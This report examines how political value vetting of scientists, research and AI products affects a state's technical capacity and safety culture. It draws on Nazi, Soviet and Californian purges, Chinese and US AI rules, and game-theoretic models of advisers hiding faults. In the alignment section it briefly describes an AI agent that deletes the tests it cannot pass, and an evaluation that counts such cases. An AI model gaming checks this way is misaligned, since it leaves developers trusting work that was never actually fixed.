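# How Political Value Vetting Affects a State's AI Capacity and Safety Culture

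## What is political value vetting?

Political value vetting is the official screening of people, research or products for agreement with approved political values. The government makes a job, grant or licence depend on agreement with an official line, which is a set of statements that it requires or expects people and products to affirm, or at least not to contradict. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China all vetted their scientists this way, and the United States vetted its own less severely in the early Cold War. Since 2023, both China and the United States have written political criteria into rules for artificial intelligence (AI).

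Such screening may affect both a state's ability to build advanced AI and its ability to tell when an AI system has gone wrong. These effects are hard to isolate, mostly because vetting rarely happens on its own. Purges have coincided with racial persecution, wars, secrecy and poverty, any of which can damage science without political vetting.

### People, research and products

Vetting of people decides who may hold a post. In 1950 the regents of the University of California, its governing board, required every employee to sign an oath that they did not belong to the Communist Party. The oath had nothing to do with anyone's research, and employees had to sign it whether or not they had access to classified work. Dozens of faculty members, many of them scientists, left for other institutions in protest, and the university fired others, some of them tenured, according to *"Ideologically Correct"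 Science* (2003), a comparative history of six countries by Gordin, Grunden and colleagues.

Research vetting decides which topics, methods or conclusions are allowed. In August 2025, the US executive order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* required the head of each federal agency to designate a senior appointee to set up a review of discretionary grants for consistency with agency priorities and "the national interest". Rules that the White House proposed in May 2026 would give political appointees the final say on grants (Vergano, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*, 2026). By August, some members of Congress were trying to put the rules on hold (Kovac, *U.S. lawmakers push to put controversial OMB research grant rules on hold*).

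Not every review of this kind counts as vetting. Elected governments decide how much to spend on cancer and how much on fusion, and somebody has to check that the money goes there. For James Andrews, a historian of Soviet science, the warning sign is when officials go beyond administering funds and constrain peer review (the assessment of research by other specialists) because they have already decided which theories or methods are valid or important. The Soviet Communist Party went much further, controlling higher degrees, promotions and scientific publishing. The American order is ambiguous by this standard. An appointee could use "the national interest" to favour battery research or to block a study with an unwelcome conclusion, and only the record of refused grants would show which had happened. In the order's preamble, the Trump administration complained that federal grants had trained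 doctoral candidates in critical race theory, so ideas were at least part of the target.

Product vetting determines what content a product may present. It used to concern books and films, but now concerns language models, which can produce text on any subject. Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires companies that offer such services to the mainland public to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the nation's image. The American counterpart, an executive order printed in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers only what the government buys. It limits federal agencies to language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

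### Screening that looks similar

Political value vetting is the screening of people or products for political agreement. Governments also screen for other reasons. A security clearance is meant to establish whether someone can keep secrets, and a competence test whether they can do the work. Racial exclusion removes people because of their descent, whatever they believe. Ordinary safety rules keep products from injuring or cheating their users. Real cases often combine political vetting with these other kinds of screening.

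The Nazis used the *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* (1933) to purge the German state. Section 2 dismissed officials who lacked the usual training or qualifications. Section 3 retired officials "of non-Aryan descent", with exceptions for those who had held office since before the First World War, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the war. Section 4 allowed the dismissal of anyone whose past political activity did not guarantee unreserved support for "the national state". Only section 4 is political value vetting as defined here, although section 2 was also partly political because it applied only to people who became officials after 9 November 1918, the day the republic began. Gordin and colleagues estimate that perhaps 15 percent of scientists lost their positions in the first year of Nazi rule, but this figure combines racial and political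 dismissals, so it doesn't show how many scientists were lost to political vetting alone.

The line between security clearances and political vetting can also blur. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission stripped J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, of his clearance. Its reasons included his past association with radical causes, "defects in character", and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The first two might conceivably bear on whether he would keep secrets, but his opposition to the bomb was policy advice. A few years earlier, some legislators had wanted to require a clearance and an FBI background check for everyone who applied to the new National Science Foundation for unclassified research funding. Scientific organisations defeated that proposal but accepted a loyalty oath to get the bill passed. Because unclassified research contains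 no secrets, the clearance requirement would have been hard to distinguish from political vetting.

In AI, political requirements are mostly confused with safety requirements. The article of the Chinese measures that demands socialist values also requires companies to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and make generated content more accurate and reliable. A company must satisfy the whole list before releasing a model, and much of it could appear in any country's law. The American order also combines the two. It requires models to be truthful and admit uncertainty, which any buyer would want, but it also names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a dogma, which is a political decision. So politics accounts for only part of the money or performance a company loses in complying with either text, and the company would have lost the rest anyway.

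### Capacity, safety culture and alignment

Technical capacity means a state's ability to produce, judge and use advanced technology, including the skill of its own staff. People tend to forget the ability to judge. A ministry with enough money can buy an AI system even if nobody on its staff can tell whether the system does what the seller promised.

Safety culture means an organisation's shared habits of putting safety first, including reporting faults without fear of punishment. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl accident, and other writers began using it before its meaning was settled. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority".

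The advisory group's practical advice is that good managers treat an error mainly as experience to learn from, and encourage staff to identify and report flaws in their own work, including errors with no apparent consequences. Managers may still discipline someone for gross negligence or repeated failures, but they must avoid sanctions that lead people to conceal errors. Governments must give regulators enough staff, funding and powers, and the freedom to work "without undue interference". The group wrote this advice as an ideal. It is a standard for judging organisations and does not prove that open reporting prevents accidents, but it does indicate where vetting might do harm. If superiors can read a fault report as a sign of disloyalty, staff can be punished for reporting a fault as well as for causing it.

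Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, and the agent deletes the tests it cannot pass. The agent is misaligned, however skilled it may be, because it pursued something other than what the company wanted. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, run by its developer, a government or an outside group. To check for this kind of misalignment, an evaluator might give an agent a few hundred repair tasks in which deleting the tests is easy, and count how often it does so.

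A regulator who asks a model political questions is also running an evaluation, but of a different property than alignment. A model can give the approved answer to every question about history or government and still delete the tests its code is meant to pass. Alignment here means doing what the developer intends, which is different from having good values. A model that recites party doctrine because its developer intended it to is aligned in that respect.

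### The rival views

The classic case against vetting comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes four norms that scientists treat as binding. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race, nationality, religion or class of the person making it. Communism, in his sense, means that findings belong to everyone, so keeping them secret violates the norm. The third norm is disinterestedness. Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest, and he thought they behave well because expert colleagues check their results. Organised scepticism means withholding judgement until the evidence is in, even about beliefs that a church or a state holds sacred.

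Vetting conflicts most directly with Merton's norm of universalism. He applied the norm to scientific careers as well as claims, and argued that barring anyone from science for a reason other than incompetence damages the growth of knowledge. He held provisionally that a democratic order gives science room to develop, but he also wrote that science is not confined to democracies and listed Louis XIV and Peter the Great among its patrons.

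Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made a stronger claim in *The Republic of Science* (1962): "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." He became involved in these debates after visiting the Soviet Union in 1935. There, as Beddelem recounts in an essay on Polanyi's politics, the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin told him that comprehensive planning of science did not conflict with a limited academic freedom. Polanyi answered by comparing science to a large jigsaw puzzle. Many helpers finish it fastest when they work in sight of one another, because each piece one helper fits shows the others what has become possible. If a single director controlled them all, their joint effectiveness would drop to that of the director. Scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading one another's results and choosing their next problem accordingly, and nobody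 can plan the outcome because nobody knows it beforehand. In January 1945, for example, Polanyi and Bertrand Russell could not think of one technical use for relativity, and the first atomic bomb exploded within months.

Polanyi thought that journals must reject cranks, and that scientists should judge one another's work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. He admitted that this screening sometimes suppresses good unorthodox work. It differs from political value vetting in who does the screening and what standard they use.

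Polanyi's argument has two weaknesses for this report. He set aside research done in industrial and government laboratories, and companies now do most of the leading AI work. He also believed that all Soviet scientific progress came from original minds following their own problems, which lets him count every Soviet success as a success for freedom. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings seriously but would state his main conclusions more moderately, which seems right. His puzzle analogy explains why a director who picks everyone's problems would slow science down, but it applies less well to a government that imposes an oath and then leaves the signatories alone.

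Gordin and colleagues reject the wider thesis and name Merton among those who got it wrong. In their comparison, no ideology, including liberal democracy, proved better than another at driving science. Regimes that needed their scientists did whatever it took to harness them, and scientists did what they had to do to keep working. One result is the exempted field, a branch of science that a vetting state shields from ideological review because it needs the results. Soviet physics became one when nuclear weapons became a prospect. Gordin and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference in scientific performance to money and talent. Wartime Japan rarely jailed scientists for their opinions and had no official doctrine of science comparable to the German or Soviet ones, yet it failed to produce an atomic bomb, long-range guided missiles or advanced radar, which they attribute to scarce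 raw materials, a weak industrial base and limited technical capacity. They conclude that a regime's ideology predicts its scientific performance poorly, but they do not claim that vetting is harmless, and their chapter describes disastrous episodes, including Soviet genetics.

Governments that vet usually say they are defending something. Merton quoted Bernhard Rust, the Nazi education minister, who said in 1936 that the regime had removed Marxists because they supported a doctrine of upheaval, never because they were scientists, and that the ideal of value-free science had given them convenient cover. In a later note, Merton added a 1948 Soviet editorial dismissing universal, classless science as a fiction. He replied that a nation's culture may well influence which problems its scientists choose, but it does not affect whether their answers are correct.

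The 2025 American order starts from the opposite premise, that neutrality is attainable and that AI developers have departed from it. Its main example is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. Merton accepted that political authorities might have to step in to maintain universal standards, so if developers really had put ideology ahead of accuracy, removing it would serve his norm, provided that officials applied an impersonal criterion and not their own preference. The stated aims of the Chinese measures are national security, the public interest and the "healthy development" of AI. A loss of accuracy would therefore count heavily against the American order but would not refute the case for the Chinese measures, because a government might knowingly accept that loss for the sake of public order.

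### What would count as a test

Judging how vetting affects a state's science requires comparing what the state accomplished with what it would have accomplished with the same people and money but no vetting. Merton called this the "ratio of scientific achievement to scientific potentialities." A state's record of achievements is not enough to establish the effect. The Soviet Union vetted its scientists and built a hydrogen bomb, which shows that vetting did not prevent the bomb, but not whether vetting delayed it or whether other work suffered. Germany purged its universities and lost its lead in physics, but racial persecution and a world war also contributed to that decline.

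Nobody can observe that second quantity. Gordin and colleagues say we will never know what research American scientists might have pursued without the pressure to work for the national security state. The nearest substitute is to compare fields or institutes within one country that officials screened heavily with others they mostly left alone, since these share an economy and a war. This comparison can exaggerate the harm of vetting, because states exempt the fields they care about and also fund them generously, so the gap between physics and genetics may partly reflect budgets. It can also understate the harm, because fear can spread from a purged field to a spared one and make both do worse.

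If Merton and Polanyi are right, heavily screened fields should fall behind even when money and talent are equal. If Gordin and colleagues are right, the gap should be small wherever the state badly wants results. A government that says it is removing bias should be able to point to fields or products that became more accurate after the screening began.

Safety culture is harder to test than scientific output, because a discovery leaves a publication or a working machine, while a fault that nobody dared to report may leave no record. A low count of reported failures can mean that a laboratory is safe or that its staff have learned to keep quiet. To find out which, someone has to find the failures another way, such as through an outside inspection or an archive opened years later, and check how many the staff had reported.

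## Why might vetting cost a state skill or information?

Vetting could damage a state's technical work in two main ways. The state can lose skilled people, because officials turn some of them away and have to choose from whoever is left. It can also lose information, because the people who stay may keep quiet about a fault if reporting it makes them look disloyal. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of both losses. The models show what the losses depend on and when vetting would do no harm or even some good, but they can't show how large either loss has been in a real country.

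### Choosing from a smaller pool

Suppose a ministry wants one person to run a laboratory and has 100 candidates. Their skill follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) on a scale like that of an IQ test, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of candidates score between 85 and 115. On average, the best of the 100 would score about 138. Now suppose the ministry first rejects everyone who fails a political test unrelated to skill. The best remaining candidate would score about 134 on average if 50 pass, and about 123 if only 10 pass.

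The figures for 100 and 50 come from *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026), which gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws as 5.015 standard deviations. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the highest draw is on average half that distance above the mean (Cook, 2022, *Order statistics for normal distributions*).

Losing the first 50 candidates makes the ministry's best remaining candidate only 0.26 standard deviations worse, because the best person in a large pool usually has near-equals. Losing the next 40 lowers the best by another 0.71. A mild filter therefore does little harm on this measure. If officials had removed 15 percent of candidates at random, which is the share Gordin and colleagues estimate was removed in the first year of Nazi rule, the best remaining candidate would have been only about 0.06 standard deviations worse. So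 if a purge of that size seriously damaged a field, it probably either removed a larger share of the best people or did its damage some other way.

A ministry staffing a whole laboratory loses more per hire than one filling a single post, because it also needs the candidates ranked below the best. If it hires the best five of 20 candidates, the average hire should be 1.21 standard deviations above the mean, based on expected values in a table from the University of Washington. If a political test first removes half the candidates, that average falls to 0.74, a loss of 0.48. The expected score of the best candidate falls by only 0.33.

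This assumes the ministry can recognise skill. If its interviews and references correlate with true skill at only 0.5, then both the benefit of a large pool and the loss from shrinking it are half as big, and rejecting 50 of 100 candidates lowers the expected skill of the person hired by 0.13 standard deviations.

The more important assumption is that the political test is unrelated to skill. If the 50 candidates who pass are the least skilled, the best of them is only average and the ministry loses about 2.5 standard deviations of skill, but it loses nothing if they are the most skilled. The number rejected is the same in both cases, so the connection between skill and political acceptability can matter far more than the rejection rate.

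### Why a ruler might prefer the less able

The loyalty-competence trade-off is a theoretical reason to expect vetting to reduce a state's skill. It is the claim that a ruler who selects for loyalty gets less able subordinates. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) gave the first model of this trade-off for autocracies, according to the political scientist Gehlbach in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*. In their model, competence itself makes a subordinate dangerous to the ruler.

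In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler appoints a vizier, or chief minister, whom a plotter then tries to win over. A competent vizier is better at judging whether the plotter is strong enough to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that three plots in ten would succeed and that a vizier who joins a failed plot dies. A vizier who can't tell strong plots from weak ones stays loyal, because joining would kill him seven times out of ten. One who can tell them apart betrays the ruler in exactly the three cases where betrayal works. The ruler could offer a bigger reward for loyalty, but he can only pay it if he survives, so the offer is worth least when the plot is strongest. Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers, especially weak ones, will knowingly hire mediocre people.

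How much harm a mediocre official does depends on the job. Sonin (2013) used the model in a newspaper column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, to explain why several Russian ministers had spoken out against the "anti-Magnitsky act", a law that barred Americans from adopting Russian children, while members of parliament kept silent. Sonin argued that ministers have more responsibility, so an autocrat can't fill those posts with people who are extremely loyal and extremely incompetent. The ministers may have had other reasons for speaking out, so this example illustrates the model more than it tests it.

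Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reaches a similar result with a different model. In each period, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival, and also does another job, such as running economic policy. If the dictator falls, the next one may hire the subordinate. Less competent subordinates turn out to be more loyal, plausibly because they can expect less from a successor. Dictators who care about performance hire more competent people and fall sooner. Patient dictators hire incompetent people more often, as do dictators who benefit little from competence.

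*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* makes a military version of this argument. It argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising. The exception is when a radical movement threatens the whole elite, because a competent army then has to fight for its own survival too.

Some autocrats can appoint capable subordinates. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the subordinate himself may try to take over. Dictators in the model generally choose someone neither too incompetent nor too competent, and Gehlbach's example is Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov. An incompetent ruler may do without a deputy, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. A very competent ruler can risk having an able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk could in Turkey, though Gehlbach regards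 such partnerships as exceptional.

These models describe ministers and generals. A physicist or machine learning engineer can rarely overthrow a ruler, so Egorov and Sonin's argument probably applies to the few people at the top of a weapons programme or security agency, and hardly at all to the staff below them. Zakharov's argument applies to more of the staff, because a good engineer can work for the next government, or abroad, and so has less to lose by falling out with this one. Sonin and Zakharov would also both expect a ruler to accept able people where he badly needs results, which is consistent with some fields being exempt from vetting.

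Vetting also measures something different from the loyalty in these models. A loyal vizier stands by the ruler when a plot looks likely to succeed. No official can observe that in advance, so governments check oaths, memberships and public statements instead. An opportunist will sign any oath, while a principled person who would never join a plot may refuse, as many did at the University of California. A state could therefore lose skill through vetting without getting much loyalty.

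The trade-off can also get worse over time. Egorov and Sonin argue in a later paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, that repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence, and his decisions get worse. The disasters they have in mind, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, also involved subordinates who knew better but couldn't stop the decision.

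### Why an honest adviser may stop warning

A state can lose information even if every skilled person stays and wants it to succeed. Morris (2001) shows this in *Political Correctness* with a model of an adviser who shares an official's goals but still has a reason to mislead him. One of his examples is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism and did not want to seem so. An engineer who finds a fault in a project the government has praised is in a similar position.

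The project is equally likely to have a serious fault (state 1) or to be sound (state 0). The adviser sees a signal that is correct with probability g, which lies between one half and one. With probability L she is "good" and wants what the official wants. Otherwise she is "bad" and, as a saboteur might, wants him to believe there is a fault whatever she has seen. The official cannot tell which she is. She sends him either a warning or an all-clear, and he decides how far to hold the project back, from 0 (carry on) to 1 (stop it). His loss is the squared difference between his decision and the true state, so his best decision equals the probability he assigns to a fault. Afterwards the official learns the true state and revises his opinion of the adviser, and they play a second round about a new project.

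Morris solves the game backwards. In the last round the adviser has no future reputation to protect, so a good adviser reports her signal honestly and a bad one always warns. An all-clear can then only come from a good adviser, and the official puts the chance of a fault at 1 - g. A warning is harder to interpret:

- If there is a fault, he hears a warning with probability Lg + (1 - L), because a good adviser warns when her signal is correct and a bad one warns anyway.
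- If there is no fault, he hears a warning with probability L(1 - g) + (1 - L), because a good adviser sometimes gets a false signal.

These probabilities add up to 2 - L. Since the two states are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a fault after a warning as

(1 - L + Lg) / (2 - L).

Suppose the adviser's signal is right nine times in ten (g = 0.9), and the official would put the chance of a fault at 0.5 without advice. If he is 90 percent sure that she is good, her warning raises his estimate to 0.83. If he is 50 percent sure, it rises to 0.63, and if he is 20 percent sure, only to 0.54. This gives a good adviser a reason to guard her reputation even if she doesn't care about her career, because she wants him to listen next time.

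In the first round, a warning somewhat lowers her reputation with the official even when it is correct, because bad advisers warn more often than good ones. If they didn't, a warning would carry no stigma, and a bad adviser would then warn every time. The table gives the values calculated from Morris's formulas when g = 0.9 and the bad adviser cares equally about both rounds, in which case she always warns.

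| Chance that the adviser is good (L) | Official's estimate of a fault after her warning | Chance that she is good, after a correct warning | Chance that she is good, after a false warning | How many times more the next decision must matter before a good adviser may hide a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 8 |

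If an adviser gives an all-clear, the chance that she is good rises to 1 in all three rows, even if the project then fails, because a bad adviser would never give one. So an engineer who correctly reports a fault looks slightly less loyal than before, even though wrongly declaring the project sound would have given her a perfect reputation for loyalty.

The last column compares what a good adviser's warning achieves now with the influence she loses later by giving it. She has a reason to hide a fault only if the next decision matters much more than this one: about 96 times as much if the official already trusts her, but only 8 times as much if he distrusts her. So suspicion makes officials ignore honest advisers, and it also makes those advisers less reliable.

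Even 8 is a high ratio, so in this two-round version advisers would rarely stay silent in order to be heard next time. An adviser who expects to give advice for decades has more future influence to protect, but Morris finds that a longer relationship has mixed effects, because honesty also has more time to earn trust. Political vetting raises the stakes much more directly, because the state can make her salary, her career and perhaps her liberty depend on her reputation. Morris's main results hold whatever her reason for valuing that reputation. With more at stake, she may withhold a warning about something important to avoid even a small drop in reputation.

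Once good advisers start to hide faults, the problem reinforces itself. The official knows that an all-clear may conceal a fault, so he relies on it less. A false all-clear then does less harm, so good advisers are more tempted to give one. Because fewer good advisers send warnings, warnings become even more suspect, and a bad adviser gains less by sending one. Morris proves that if a good adviser cares enough about her reputation, her messages end up unrelated to what she saw. Game theorists call this babbling. The official learns nothing about the project, and nothing about the adviser's loyalty either, because good and bad advisers now talk alike.

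The official in Morris's model knows that the all-clears are worthless, so he goes back to his starting estimate of 0.5. A real official who took them at face value would do worse, because he would be biased towards believing that all is well.

### When vetting helps

The same model shows how judging an adviser by her advice can help. Morris distinguishes three effects, two of which help the official. The discipline effect is that bad advisers sometimes report honestly to protect their reputations, and the sorting effect is that the official learns whom to trust next time. The third, the political correctness effect, hurts him because good advisers hide what they know. Any of the three can dominate, depending on how accurate the advisers are, how many are bad, and how much they care about reputation. If the good advisers keep telling the truth, the official only gains. They can do so, for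 instance, when the current decision matters more to him than the next one. If all the advisers' advice carries no information, he loses the benefits of discipline and sorting too.

The official's average loss is 0.25 with no advice. It is 0.197 with an adviser whose signal is right nine times in ten, who has a 50 percent chance of being good, and who isn't worried about her reputation. If vetting raised the chance of a good adviser to 90 percent and changed nothing else, the loss would fall to 0.119. If the same vetting frightened advisers into babbling, the loss would rise to 0.25, the same as with no advice and worse than before the vetting.

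Lost skill lowers g in the same calculation. Suppose a ministry replaces its half-trusted experts with advisers who are all good in Morris's sense but less able. If the new advisers are right 70 percent of the time, the average loss is 0.21, so the ministry was better off with the experts. The replacements have to be right about 73 percent of the time to break even. This is a fairly low bar, so a ministry where half the advisers really were saboteurs would often gain by replacing them. The case for vetting is much weaker when there are few saboteurs. If nine advisers in ten are already good, replacements have to be right about 86 percent of the time to break even.

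The effect of vetting also depends on who reads fault reports. An oath at hiring may change the mix of advisers, but it doesn't by itself make a fault report count against anyone. In Morris's benchmark without reputational pressure, a different official, who never saw the first round, makes the second decision. The practical equivalent would be to keep fault reports away from whoever judges political reliability. A state that did this would get more honest reports but lose some sorting and discipline.

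### Pressure to agree

Some of this silence would exist without politics. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when a firm pays them according to subjective evaluations. A firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. A vetted laboratory will therefore have some yes men it would have had without vetting, and a fair comparison would count only the additional ones.

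Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a firm can get both effort and truthful reports from a worker by using what they call an integrity contract. The worker has to believe that she will be paid for unwelcome news, so the contract helps less when the employer is a government that can break its promises than when it is a firm in a country with reliable courts.

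In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one because of social pressure. Each person who does this makes dissent look rarer than it is, which adds to the pressure on everyone else. Morris's adviser worries about one official, but people in Kuran's account worry about everyone around them, so they could go on concealing their views after officials had stopped checking.

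Experimental evidence supports part of this. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) asked students at two University of California campuses how far they agreed with statements on sensitive subjects, such as the removal of Confederate statues. He promised some students anonymity and led others to think that fellow students might see their answers. The public answers moved towards the views students thought acceptable. They were also 30 to 50 percent less informative than the private ones, according to a summary from Braghieri's university (Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*), so even an observer who understood the pressure would struggle to work out what the students really thought.

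A separate group of students tried to predict the answers. They tended to take public statements as sincere unless Braghieri drew their attention to the social pressure. Morris's official doesn't make this mistake, but the result suggests that a real official may not realise how much people aren't telling him.

The only penalty in this experiment was the disapproval of other students, which is much milder than losing a job. On the other hand, the students were giving opinions, so no measurement could have shown that one of them had misreported. The experiment supports the general idea that pressure causes information to be lost, but it is weak evidence of how much an engineer would hide about a cracked weld.

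### What engineers can prove

Morris assumes that the political adviser's information is "soft", a matter of expert judgement that she can't prove, but some technical findings can be proved. If the adviser could prove afterwards what she had seen, concern for her reputation could keep her honest. An engineer who reports a leaking valve can show the official the leak, and someone who finds that an AI agent deleted the tests it couldn't pass can hand over the record of what it did. Vetting should do less damage to reports like these than to judgements, such as whether a rocket is ready to launch or whether a model that behaved well in evaluations will also behave well in use.

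This protection has limits. An engineer who expects an unwelcome result can choose not to run the test, which leaves no false report for anyone to discover. The official also needs people who can understand the evidence. If vetting has already removed them, hard information may be no more useful to him than soft information.

Morris also assumes that the truth comes out after every decision. In engineering it may take years, especially when a fault causes an accident only once in a thousand uses. If an adviser has a 50 percent chance of being good, a correct warning lowers that chance to 47 percent when the truth comes out, but a warning that nobody can check lowers it to 33 percent. Acting on a correct warning can also prevent anyone from confirming it, because the official stops the project and the accident never happens.

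The official in Morris's model worries only about advisers who exaggerate faults. If he worried equally about advisers who conceal them, a good adviser could report honestly without looking worse, at least in the simple case with two possible signals. (With a finer scale, Morris expects advisers to cluster around the middle.) A government that wanted candid reports could therefore try to be as suspicious of good news as of bad news, though this will be difficult if it has an official line about the success of its own projects.

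Finally, a good adviser can remain honest if her information is perfect. The official can then treat any message that turns out to be wrong as proof of bad faith, and she has nothing to fear because hers are never wrong. But real engineers make mistakes, and if honest engineers are right nine times in ten, the same rule would label one in ten of them a saboteur after a single report.

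## What happened when scientists were dismissed or screened for their politics?

The best measurements of how a purge affects science come from Germany. The civil service law of 7 April 1933 allowed dismissal on racial and political grounds, and it covered most professors because they were civil servants. A later decree required the dismissal of every Communist Party member. In 1933 and 1934 the universities dismissed 1,111 of their 7,266 researchers. Chemistry lost 13.1 percent, physics 13.6 percent and mathematics 18.3 percent, according to *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008). Others left before anyone forced them out, including the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber, who resigned even though the law's exemptions allowed them to stay.

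### What Germany lost

Some departments lost several colleagues and others lost nobody, for reasons that had little to do with how well the rest of the department was doing. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of the losses. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) measured the output of all the physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. He compared departments that lost many scientists with those that lost few, and did the same for departments whose buildings Allied bombers had destroyed.

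Losing 10 percent of its scientists cut a department's output in the short run by 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the usual spread between departments. Losing 10 percent of its buildings to bombing cut output by 0.05 standard deviations. The bombed departments recovered, but the purged ones were still behind in 1980, when nearly everyone who had worked there in 1933 had retired or died.

The loss lasted because the departments hired weaker people afterwards. Waldinger found that dismissing star scientists did much more damage than dismissing others, since stars attract other successful scientists. A department that has lost its best people therefore attracts weaker applicants, even after the dismissals stop. Estimating the loss only from the smaller candidate pool leaves out this effect, because it means treating each hire as a fresh draw from the same population.

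In his 2008 paper, which covers 1925 to 1938, Waldinger found that losing department colleagues, even those in the same specialism, had no significant effect on the average productivity of the scientists who stayed. But losing a co-author reduced a scientist's productivity by about 12.5 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry, though only if the two had written together in the previous four years. So the departments declined mainly because they lost good scientists and replaced them with weaker ones.

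This mostly measures the effect of dismissing scientists for their Jewish descent, not of political vetting. About 87 percent of the dismissed chemists and 79 percent of the dismissed mathematicians were Jewish or of Jewish descent. If the other 13 percent of the chemists were dismissed for political reasons, political vetting removed about 1.7 percent of all chemists. For mathematicians, the figure is at most about 4 percent. The pattern was similar at the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran Germany's leading research institutes. Out of 767 staff in its mostly state-funded institutes, it had dismissed 45 "non-Aryans" and at least 14 political dissidents by March 1934, as Beyler, Kojevnikov and Wang report in *Purges in Comparative Perspective* (2005). If Waldinger's estimate scales down in proportion, losing 1.7 percent of its staff would lower a department's output by only about 0.03 standard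 deviations.

Waldinger's estimates also can't measure how fear or conformity affected the scientists who remained. He compared German departments with one another, and all of them were under Nazi rule, so the comparison would have missed it if every physicist in the country had become more cautious. The results do suggest that seeing colleagues dismissed had little extra effect on how much scientists published, but the sciences were fairly sheltered from the regime. It interfered much more with economics, history and psychology, and the campaign for an ideological "German physics" never won over most physicists.

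### Choosing who comes in

A state can also vet by putting its own people into vacant posts, and German scientific leaders resisted this more than they resisted dismissals. Haber, who directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's institute for physical chemistry, resigned when officials made keeping his post conditional on dismissing his Jewish subordinates. The ministry replaced him with the chemist Gerhart Jander without consulting the society. The society's president, Max Planck, had mostly complied with the law, but he refused to accept Jander as more than a temporary appointment and argued that he was too narrow a specialist even for military work. In 1935 the post went to Peter Adolf Thiessen, a long-standing Nazi whom the society considered at least acceptable as a scientist. The society's budget almost doubled between 1933 and 1940, so its growth would have hidden any damage from the purge.

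The Soviet government relied more on bringing Communists into scientific institutions. Until 1928 it had tolerated scientists who worked for the state without pretending to be Communists. It then nearly doubled the membership of the Academy of Sciences and pressed it to elect party members. In January 1929 the academicians voted down three Communist candidates, but after an outcry in the press they held a second ballot and elected all three. A commission then fired 128 people, about 11 percent of the academy's full-time staff. Beyler and colleagues note that most of them were librarians, administrators and rank-and-file staff, so the direct loss of scientific talent was probably smaller than the percentage suggests. The police also arrested many older specialists, who typically returned to academic posts after 1931. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much research was lost, partly because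 the academy's institutes grew from about 1,000 staff to more than 10,000 under Stalin.

Screening can also be meant to undo earlier screening. East Germany had filled academic posts according to "cadre" plans with political requirements, and after 1989 evaluators reviewed the people who held them. *A missed opportunity?* (2026) describes how the evaluators dismissed many social scientists but usually passed natural scientists and mathematicians, whose subjects seemed relatively free of ideology. This review was easier to justify than most purges, since some of the posts had presumably gone to less able people because they were politically reliable, but the evaluators still had to distinguish poor scholars from scholars with the wrong political past.

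### The California oath

The University of California had barred Communists from its faculty since 1940. In 1949 its president, Robert Sproul, proposed an additional oath, supposedly to head off action by the state legislature. In the version that the regents approved in April 1950, employees stated that they did not belong to the party and had no commitments that conflicted with "impartial scholarship and free pursuit of truth".

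That wording reflects the main argument for the policy, that a party member had to follow the party's line and so could not be an objective scholar. Many professors agreed, and the faculty voted four to one against employing Communists, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *University of California Faculty Votes Not to Employ Communists*. They objected to the oath mainly because it singled them out and made their tenure depend on signing a form every year. The oath uncovered no Communists. The regents fired 31 faculty members for refusing to sign, and one regent who voted for the firings said that no regent had ever accused a faculty member of being a Communist, according to an essay from the UC Irvine School of Humanities.

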